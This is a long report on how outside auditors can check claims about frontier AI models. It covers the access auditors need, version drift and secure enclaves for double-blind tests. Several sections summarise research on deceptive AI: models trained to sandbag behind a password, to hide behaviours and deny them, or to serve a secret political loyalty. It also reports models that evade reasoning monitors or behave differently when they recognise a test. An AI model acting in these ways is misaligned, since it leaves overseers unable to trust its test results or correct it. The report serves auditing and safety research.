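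| Method of forgetting | Before any attack | After the best prompt-based attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who could only send prompts would have concluded that the model with representation rerouting could answer little better than by guessing. Tampering with the model showed that it had retained nearly all of its knowledge. Only the last method in the table resisted tampering well, and it impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

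Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It matched or beat unpublished prompt-based attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. So if fine-tuning fails to bring out a skill, an attacker who has only prompts will probably fail too.

Fine-tuning probably revealed biology the model already knew, although it might have taught the model the subject instead. No attack used more than 16 training steps and 128 examples, which is probably too little to teach a subject from scratch, and for six of the eight methods of forgetting, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that every version came from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

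Fine-tuning also helps against sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to perform below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two. In its first 160 person-hours, it could question the models and inspect their internal states but could not train them. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it judged two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

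But fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. An auditor checking for a dangerous skill can accept that ambiguity, because they only need to know whether the model has the skill. A bigger problem is that fine-tuning on other kinds of task did not work, so an auditor using this method to test for weapons skills would need correct answers to dangerous questions, which few people can write or should have.

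Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being trained to, and their study had only one team of auditors. Still, both studies suggest that an auditor checking a claim that a model lacks a skill should be able to fine-tune the model.

### Hidden loyalties and the limits of looking inside

White-box methods have a weaker record at finding hidden goals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each model to deny its behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

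With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best sets of tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They let the agent write the beginning of the model's answer, have the model write the user's side of the conversation, or run the model on plain text with no conversation. A second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts for each technique. A chat application does not offer this much control, but a developer could grant it without revealing the model's weights.

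Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training to deny it, but lowered the rate by three or four points on models with the stronger training. The agent also did badly with black-box tools on the hardest models, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two points.

Comparisons like this require the black-box auditor to use only queries, and an AI auditor might look for a way around that limit. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the researchers took the precaution of recording every command from the auditor, GPT-6 Astra, and reading any in which it tried to look inside the model instead of querying it.

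A narrower secret is even harder to find from outside. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when a user already seemed inclined towards them. In the intended conversations, the main models did this about 70% of the time. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never detected it with any of five black-box techniques, even when they knew what kind of user would set it off. When they knew the name, no technique exposed it in more than 17% of attempts. Each technique had only 30 attempts on each model, and by the rule of three, 30 misses are compatible with a success rate of up to 10%. The techniques may work occasionally, but an auditor could not rely on them.

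Looking at the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how concerning they were. When one in eight training conversations was part of the plot, seven of the 100 received the highest rating, and five of those seven were part of the plot. When the proportion was one in 32, three received the highest rating, and one of them was part of the plot. These numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger accept that a careful attacker might disguise the data. But an investigation can begin with a single suspicious conversation, and for this kind of secret a sample of the training data may be more useful to an auditor than a long series of interviews with the model.

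### Output probabilities and visible reasoning

Developers can reveal output probabilities and written-out reasoning without giving access to the weights, and Brundage and colleagues include both in their lowest assurance level. A tester can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular sentence by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's successive words. A single query is then enough to measure the probability of a sentence that would appear once in a million samples.

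Output probabilities are only limited help in checking the one-in-a-million claim. A model can phrase dangerous advice in countless ways, so the tester has to estimate their combined probability, and that estimate doesn't account for any filter that would have blocked the answer. The probabilities also don't show which prompts to try, and they can be misleading. In the sandbagging contest, the team that prepared the models trained some of them to copy a weaker model's probabilities as well as its answers, which helped make the sandbagging harder to detect with black-box tests.

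Visible reasoning can give a tester evidence of intent, which answers alone rarely do. A written plan to fail a test shows that the model intended to fail, and OpenAI's investigators relied heavily on what the agents had written to themselves. But the sandbagging models in the contest did not have to reason about failing, because their makers had trained them to fail directly. According to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Incriminating reasoning is therefore strong evidence against a model, but its absence is only weak evidence in the model's favour.

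### When a model recognises a test

The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research, including Anthropic's, in which models behaved differently under evaluation. Such differences weaken behavioural evidence, because a tester wants to know how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

Suppose a model fails once in a thousand real requests, but recognises 90% of test prompts and always behaves well on those. Out of 3,000 test prompts, only 300 would reveal its usual behaviour, and the chance of seeing no failures would rise from 5% to about 74%. The tester could compensate by using ten times as many prompts, but adding prompts would not help if the model recognised every test.

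Trying the test first on a model known to be dangerous does not fully solve the problem. Kaur points out that this model may not recognise the test, and testers would then overrate their ability to catch a model that does. Prompts taken from real usage logs should be harder to recognise than invented ones, which is another reason to give auditors a sample of the logs. Fine-tuning may also help, since it revealed the sandbagging models' hidden abilities. It is less useful for checking a claim about how the deployed model behaves, because fine-tuning changes the model.

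### Claims that the model cannot settle

Some claims are about what the company did, and access to the model alone can't settle them. A developer might say that it removed instructions for making pathogens from its training data. If the model reproduces such instructions, the claim is probably false. If it doesn't, the developer may have removed them, later safety training may have suppressed them, or the auditor may have used the wrong prompt. Casper and colleagues report that models' explanations of their own decisions often don't match how they reached them, so asking the model is little use. The auditor needs the training data, or a sample that the auditor chooses, and the filtering code and logs. Inspections of this kind have found images of child abuse and other illegal or hateful material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets.

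To check a claim about how a company uses a model internally, an auditor would examine permission records, usage logs and the allocation of computing power, and ask staff how they work. Testing the model would not be enough, because it gives the same answers whether ten employees use it or ten thousand agents run on it unsupervised.

Checking whether a developer followed its safety framework mostly means establishing dates and decisions. If the framework promises certain tests before release, the auditor can compare the dates in the test logs with the release date. The auditor should be able to learn from minutes and messages who approved the release and what they knew. Interviews can then help establish whether the paperwork describes what happened or was completed afterwards. The auditor needs access to the model only if the framework's requirements depend on what the model can do, as they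 may have in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. Even an auditor with every internal record should therefore read customer complaints.

### The case for black-box tests

An auditor can check many claims by querying the finished system, and the results definitely apply to that system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box tests are cheaper, work on models of any design and remain usable after the developer changes how it trains them. They also expose fewer trade secrets. If a company claims that its hiring system treats men and women alike, an auditor can submit matched applications and compare the results. The auditor can find a difference without access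 to the system's internal workings, though these might help explain it.

White-box results are also hard to interpret, which strengthens this case. In *AuditBench*, one tool correctly pointed to programming-competition formats while the agent was investigating a model that faked solutions to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to confess to faults they did not have. In the sandbagging contest, classifiers trained on the models' internal states correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also flagged honest models with odd habits such as using double negatives. The auditors had trouble deciding which of these signals to trust, and a regulator could hardly fine a company on such evidence.

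These results are evidence against particular tools more than against white-box access in general. The agent in AuditBench was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same information. Fine-tuning, which worked well, also requires more than black-box access. When an auditor can have only some kinds of deeper access, the experiments suggest that fine-tuning and training data are more useful than reading internal states.

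*Comments for NIST's "Zero Draft" on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025), a submission to the US standards agency, proposes a compromise in which auditors would get black-box access and the training data, but not the training procedure or the model's design, which would stay off-limits to protect trade secrets. Auditors could then check many claims about bias and privacy. They could not fine-tune the model to look for a dangerous skill, or check a developer's statement about how it trained the model.

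The table below gives the least access that could reasonably support each kind of claim, assuming auditors can tell which version of the model they are testing.

| Claim | Least sufficient access | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model got a certain score on a published test | Black-box access, with the exact prompts, settings and scoring code | The test may not measure the danger |
| The product gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million ordinary requests | Black-box access for about three million requests, drawn from usage logs | The grader may miss dangerous answers, and the model may recognise the test |
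| The safeguards withstand determined attackers | Repeated attacks by skilled testers on the product, and on a comparison model with known weaknesses | A better attacker may succeed |
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | A version without filters or refusal training, and permission to fine-tune it | Fine-tuning may fail to bring out the skill |
| The model has no hidden loyalty or goal | None is known to be sufficient; training data and fine-tuning help most | A careful attacker may have disguised the training data |
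| The developer kept certain material out of the training data | The data or a sample chosen by the auditor, with filtering code and logs | The developer may have withheld part of the data |
| Employees use the model internally only as the company describes | Permission records, usage logs, computing records and staff interviews | Some use may have left no record |
| The developer followed its safety framework | Dated test logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | The framework may be too vague to break |

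## Whether a test result can be tied to the model in use

Even with the right kind of access, an audit is of little use if it tests the wrong version of a model. A product name such as Claude or ChatGPT covers a changing mixture of weights, prompts, filters and settings, so an auditor can run a test correctly and report it honestly, yet describe a model that no customer uses.

### How the tested model and the product drift apart

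A new version of a model can behave quite differently from the old one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites earlier research in which the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months. That research compared versions that were openly identified as different.

A developer can also change a product's behaviour without altering the model's weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which people using xAI's Grok on the social network X got a version with a modified system prompt. The explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

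In spring 2026 customers complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. In early March the company lowered how much the model reasons by default before it answers. Later that month, a bug made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. In April a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. None of the changes affected the API, so an auditor who tested the same models through it that spring would have got accurate results for the API that did not apply to Claude Code.

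Two customers can also get different versions on the same day. Developers sometimes intend this, as when OpenAI gives vetted security specialists more permissive models, but it can happen by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that in August 2025 a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. On Amazon's cloud service the peak was 0.18%, and on Google's it was below 0.0004%. A customer sent to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Both accounts come from the company itself, but it had little reason to invent faults like these.

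### A special version for the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the organisation LMArena, ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (announcement reproduced in Willison, *Llama 4*). That version was different from the one people could download.

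LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), they showed that the leaderboard version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Meta had called the leaderboard version "experimental", which hinted at a difference but did not tell readers what it was. Because Maverick was open-weight, anyone could run the released version and compare its answers with those on the leaderboard. If the model had been closed, outsiders could have compared the leaderboard answers only with whatever the developer's API returned that day.

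*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before the Llama 4 release. The site did not guarantee that a ranked model matched the one on the company's public API. It had also silently removed 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but LMArena's own statement supports them on Llama 4 Maverick.

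A developer could treat a safety audit the same way by submitting several versions and publishing the result for the most cautious one. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently. An audit agreement could include the same rule and let the auditor take the model from the live service instead of accepting the version the developer sends.

### Why two runs of one version disagree

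A second run of a test will rarely give exactly the same score, even if nobody changes anything, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word.

A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that switches off random choice. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in the batch slightly alter the model's calculations, as do different chips and software. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that word may change everything it writes afterwards. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same two open-weight models, and the outputs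 never matched exactly.

Test results vary more for agents, because agents work with tools that also change. A website may be down on the second run, or a software package may have a new version. If the test has a time limit, the agent may complete fewer steps when the server is busy.

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a large pool. The standard error measures how far such a score typically falls from the model's score on the whole pool:

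√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

A second run on 500 fresh questions has the same standard error of 1.8 points, so the standard error of the difference between the runs is √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. If the model has not changed, the two scores will be within twice that, about 5 points, 95% of the time. A fall from 80% to 76% is therefore weak evidence that the developer changed the model.

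A developer that tests many versions can also get a higher top score by chance. If 27 equally good versions each answered a different set of 500 questions, the best score would on average be about two standard errors, or 3.6 points, too high.

Asking the same questions in both runs makes the comparison much more precise, because a hard question is hard both times. Only questions whose result changes between right and wrong affect the difference in scores. If d results change and the model has not, the standard error of the difference is √d ÷ 500. With 50 changed results it is 1.4 points, so the two scores should be within about 2.8 points of each other. With 20 it is 0.9 points, and the margin is about 1.8. If the 3% drop that Anthropic found means three points, it could easily have gone unnoticed in two runs on different questions, but two runs on the same 500 would probably have raised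 suspicion.

To use this method, the auditor has to keep the result for every question, not just the total. It also helps to run the test twice on the same day to learn how many results change by chance. The narrower margin applies only to whether the model has changed. The margin for how well it would do on other questions is still 1.8 points either way.

### What a fingerprint of the weights proves

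A developer can calculate a code, called a hash, from the file that holds a model's weights. If the file gives the same hash a year later, nobody has altered any of the weights. An auditor can put the hash in the report, and a later auditor can use it to confirm that the developer has supplied the same file.

But the text customers receive doesn't show which file produced it, so a developer could keep the audited file in storage and serve a different one. The hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, the filters or the default amount of reasoning, so none of the three Claude Code changes would have altered it. The auditor can hash those files and settings too, but the text doesn't show whether they were used either.

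A model's hash can also change when its behavior barely does. Companies often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory, and the smaller file has a different hash. To confirm that a service runs a particular file, someone has to watch the server load it or rely on hardware attestation, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest remedy if companies adopt it.

### Comparing the answers

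An auditor can instead test whether the service's answers look like those of the audited model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) give a trusted copy and the service the same 25 Wikipedia excerpts to continue, about ten times each, and compare the answers word fragment by word fragment. If answers from the same source resemble one another more than they resemble answers from the other source, the service is probably using a different model or different settings from the trusted copy.

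Gao and colleagues set their test to wrongly flag an identical model as different 5% of the time. At that setting, it detected quantization and hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials. It always detected a completely different model, except for pairs within the Llama family. For example, it told the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 apart 75% of the time. In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantization, a watermark or a badly implemented setting.

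Cai and colleagues got worse results with the same test. It detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. Programs trained to recognise a model's style also could not tell quantized models from the originals. When asked about themselves, models could name their family but seldom their size.

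*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for services that use a substitute model for only some answers. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest company's unusual settings tend to raise or lower this measure for all the answers together, so the test corrects for that shift and counts the answers that still stand out. When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, the test used 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in total, and detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Under the same conditions, a version of Gao and colleagues' test that allowed for honest companies' varied settings detected none of the swaps tried.

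But *API-TAIL* almost completely missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, it never detected the swap when one answer in ten came from the older release, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when one in four did. This is a serious gap for auditors because an older release is an obvious substitute for a newer one.

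All these comparisons need a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama, but only the developer holds a closed model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the official service as the reference to test unofficial services that claimed to offer the same models. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's. This method can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer whose official service runs a different model from the one it gave the auditor.

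An auditor with hosted access could check whether customers get the audited model by collecting answers from the audited copy and later comparing them with answers bought through ordinary customer accounts. Gao and colleagues' method needs only text from both sides, so the company would not have to hand over the weights. The prompts should include dangerous requests, as some did in *Real Money, Fake Models*, because a company could switch off a safety filter without changing how the product continues a Wikipedia article. A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass does not certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the samples in it.

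### Watching a service between audits

An auditor who wants to know only whether a service has changed does not need a copy of the weights and can compare the service's current answers with its past ones. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first word fragment of each reply. The probabilities varied slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers looked for large, sudden shifts in the average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI services they watched. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed.

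Hourly checks by this method would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, revealed probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only text. It uses prompts for which two first words of the reply are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, the reply sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other, and even a small change to the weights can make it always start with the same one.

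Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in eight of 53 services. A public notice confirmed one of these changes, in which a company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first word. It would have the same problem with any closed model whose developer hides the reasoning.

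Both methods are inexpensive ways to detect that something has changed. They can't distinguish a new model from new chips, and they would miss a filter that blocks only dangerous requests, because it would not affect the reply to "x". A detected change is a good reason to repeat a safety test, but the safeguards may have changed even if neither method detects anything.

### Snapshots, change notices and repeat tests

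A snapshot lets a second auditor check the first one's findings. It should include the system prompt, filters and agent software as well as the weights. Many developers already sell access to dated versions, which serve a similar purpose until the developer retires them. If the developer keeps the snapshot, the first auditor should keep its hash, so that the developer can't later supply a safer version unnoticed.

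A snapshot preserves a past version of the model, so an auditor can't use it to establish what customers use today. For that, the auditor needs notice of changes. A useful notice would give the date, what changed, which customers it affects and the results of the developer's own tests. It should cover changes to prompts, filters and default settings as well as new models. But a developer can't report a change it hasn't detected, and Anthropic took weeks to find the faults of August 2025.

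The auditor therefore also has to test the live service again. It could repeat a short set of the original questions after each notice or alarm, and save the full test for major releases. It should run some of these checks through ordinary accounts, at different times and through every route customers use to reach the model, so that the developer can't easily recognise them.

Rare faults take many checks to find. If 0.8% of sessions reach the wrong server, an auditor needs about 375 separate sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted session. Sending 375 requests from one account would be much less informative if the service keeps routing that account to the same server.

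### What a repeatable record contains

An auditor's report usually gives a score and a short description of the method. Another auditor would need much more to repeat the test on a closed model.

| What to record | Why a second auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Version name, hash of the weights and any quantization | To confirm that the snapshot is the same model |
| System prompt, filters and agent software, with their versions | To rebuild the product around the model |
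| Dates, type of account and route of access | To find out which customers had this version |
| Temperature, length limits and amount of reasoning | To avoid mistaking a changed setting for a changed model |
| Every prompt, with any earlier conversation | To ask exactly the same questions |
| A copy of the tools and test environment, with time and spending limits | To give an agent the same chance of success |
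| Scoring code, instructions to human graders, and the version of any AI grader | To apply the same standard |
| Every answer and score, including failed and abandoned runs | To compare results question by question and detect selective reporting |
| The difference between runs that would count as a disagreement | To stop either side from choosing a margin after seeing the result |
| Answers to a fixed set of comparison prompts | To check later whether the live service still matches |

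If an auditor uses a closed AI model to grade answers, the model's developer may update or retire it, and the same answers could then get different scores. The auditor can use an open-weight grader and keep a copy of it, or have people grade a sample of the answers so that a later auditor can compare a new grader's scores with theirs.

Storage is cheap. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take up two terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost about $40 a month, or $2,400 over the five years that SB 53 sets for keeping unredacted documents. Storing the text of three million requests and answers, at five kilobytes each, would add about 30 cents a month.

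Running the snapshot costs far more than storing it. If it needs 16 specialised chips at $3 an hour each, a day's use costs about $1,150, and keeping it permanently ready costs about $420,000 a year. Developers could reasonably keep old versions in storage and load them only when an auditor asks. Repeating the three million requests on a commercial service would cost $30,000, assuming 1,000 word fragments per request and a price of $10 per million fragments. Brundage and colleagues put even the lightest audit at $300,000 or more, so a stored snapshot and an occasional repeat would add fairly little to the cost of an audit.

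Keeping snapshots also creates security risks and maintenance problems that are harder to price. Every snapshot is another copy of the weights that a thief could steal, and the transcripts may contain dangerous instructions or customers' private data. Old models also depend on software and chips that companies stop maintaining, so after a few years the second auditor may have to run the snapshot on newer machines. The auditor should first repeat a few hundred of the original questions to measure how much the new equipment alone changes the answers.

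## Whether auditors can be admitted without exposing secrets

An auditor can test a snapshot only if the developer gives an outsider access to it, and developers worry that this will expose their secrets. Auditors also need to keep their unpublished test questions secret, because the questions lose much of their value once the developer has seen them.

### What each side has to protect

The developer's most valuable secret is the weights. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the developer may have reason to keep them even from some of its own staff. Even the size of the weights can be sensitive, as McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The code that runs the model reveals how the model works, and usage logs contain customers' private conversations.

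An ordinary test through an API exposes the auditor's questions, because each one reaches the developer's servers as readable text. The developer can promise not to store them, but the auditor can't confirm that it didn't, and questions can end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. It also cites a finding that leaked questions raise scores more in larger models, which are the ones auditors most want to test.

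Auditors could avoid this by running the model on their own machines. But as far as Trask and colleagues know, no developer has ever given an outside evaluator a readable copy of frontier weights to protect the evaluator's questions.

### From request to result

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software called PySyft for hosted access, tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the steps:

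1. Each side supplies a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher uses the mock versions to write a test program, and submits it with rules on what may go in, what may come out and how it may run.
3. Both sides read the program and the rules, and either can refuse.
4. Each side sends its real secret, encrypted, to the machine that will run the test.
5. The machine runs the program, sends the result to the people named in the rules, deletes everything else and shuts down.

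The test put no real secrets at risk, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, but moving the files and running the test took just 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving. At that rate, an auditor running 100 programs, each depending on the previous result, would take up about 45 hours of both sides' time.

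The result can also leak secrets. An average score reveals very little, but a long table of results could reveal a lot if the program hides pieces of the weights in it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) suggests limiting the speed of the connection, among other safeguards. At ten kilobytes a second, copying a model with a trillion weights would take more than six years, while copying the text of three million requests and answers would take about 17 days. Records of a model's internal states are much larger than text, so a program that uses them should analyse them on the machine and send out only a summary.

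### Where the test runs

The parties can set up hosted access in several ways, and can combine them.

| Arrangement | Whom the parties must trust | Tests it allows | What could leak or be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room at the developer's offices | The developer to supply the right model and full records; the auditors to keep what they learn to themselves | Nearly all, including interviews and work on the weights | Auditors may remember secrets; the developer may see the questions or hold back records |
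| Privileged remote connection | The auditor to guard its login; the developer not to keep the questions or switch models | Whatever the developer enables, up to fine-tuning | A thief could use the login; the developer could read the questions |
| Neutral host | The host's staff and security | Anything the host's machines can run | The host could copy both sides' secrets; the developer could send a safer version |
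| Approval of each program | The reviewers to spot hidden tricks; whoever runs the machine | Planned tests, but few improvised ones | A program could hide secrets in its results |
| Sealed area of a processor | The chip maker and whoever has physical control of the machine | Scored tests, and some tests of internal states | A broken chip could expose both secrets and sign false records |

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work because it gives the most control over sensitive material. They consider compulsory visits across borders unrealistic for now, since governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Voluntary visits are easier to arrange, but working on site does not guarantee access, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI.

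A neutral host, like the data centre in the French certification scheme, would have no stake in the result. But a host that held several companies' weights would be a very attractive target for thieves. Developers would probably accept one only if its staff could not read the data sent to it.

### How an enclave works

A sealed area of a processor, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, is meant to give that protection. Each chip signs statements using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts the enclave's memory. According to Anthropic, an enclave also disables the debugging tools that would let an operator watch or alter a program.

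Attestation lets the two sides check what software the enclave is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before starting it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The auditor sends a random number that must appear in the signed record, so that nobody can pass off an old record as new. The auditor then compares the hashes with those of the software the two sides agreed on. A hash doesn't reveal what the software does, so someone also has to rebuild the software from its public source code and confirm that it produces the same hash.

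Once both sides are satisfied, they send in their secrets. If everything works, the hosting company would have to conspire with the chip maker to read the data or fake the result.

The developer's code for running the model is often secret too, and code the auditor can't read might copy the questions out of the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that the developer black out the sensitive parts. A checking program then confirms that those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The auditor can hide parts of its scoring method in the same way.

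### Trials with public models

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also ties an audit to the model customers use. The enclave runs the auditor's test and publishes a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. A customer's request later goes to another enclave, which starts only if its model's hash matches the one in the record. The customer gets a signed reply that links the answer to the audited model. This would prevent a developer from secretly substituting another model, provided the developer ran its whole service in enclaves and the hashes also covered the filters and system prompt.

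The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chips (GPUs). It processed only 1.84 word fragments a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. At that speed, one machine would need about 52 years to process three million requests of 1,000 fragments each. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the cost of using the same type of processor without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 fragments, about 48 times the GPU's 12 cents. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the full model, so an audit of a compressed model may not apply exactly to the original.

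Newer GPUs have their own secure mode, which removes most of that slowdown. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared Nvidia's B200 chips with the secure mode on and off, and found that, when configured correctly, it slowed the model by a low single-digit percentage.

Secure mode slows a model more when auditors record its internal activations than when they only use it. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a 2026 trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, spread over eight GPUs. Ordinary use was about 7% slower in secure mode, but recording activations made the slowdown about 33%. The recording tool requires the main processor to send the GPU instructions one at a time instead of in a prepared batch, and secure mode encrypts all traffic between the two. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain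 used, so they have an interest in a good result, but they published the measurements behind their explanation. A third more computing time would be a minor expense in most audits. In 2025 Tlaie, who later worked on this trial, wrote with Farrell that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights.

### The test of Gemini

In the summer of 2026, Google allowed the first such test in which both sides had real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model that fits on one GPU. AVERI, the institute led by Miles Brundage, tested it with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The questions came from a safety benchmark called AILuminate, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used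 for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither auditor could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its own test and gave Google a confidential report. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

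Trask and colleagues, who include Google staff, acknowledge three weaknesses. Google's code for running the model contained proprietary functions that would have been too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it against the agreed list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

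In the trial, Google made the model, owned the cloud service and vouched for the enclave. The usual assurance that a cloud company has no reason to conspire against its customer doesn't apply when that company is also being audited. The trial is good evidence that questions can stay out of a developer's training data when the developer wants them to, but it would not satisfy an auditor who suspected Google of cheating.

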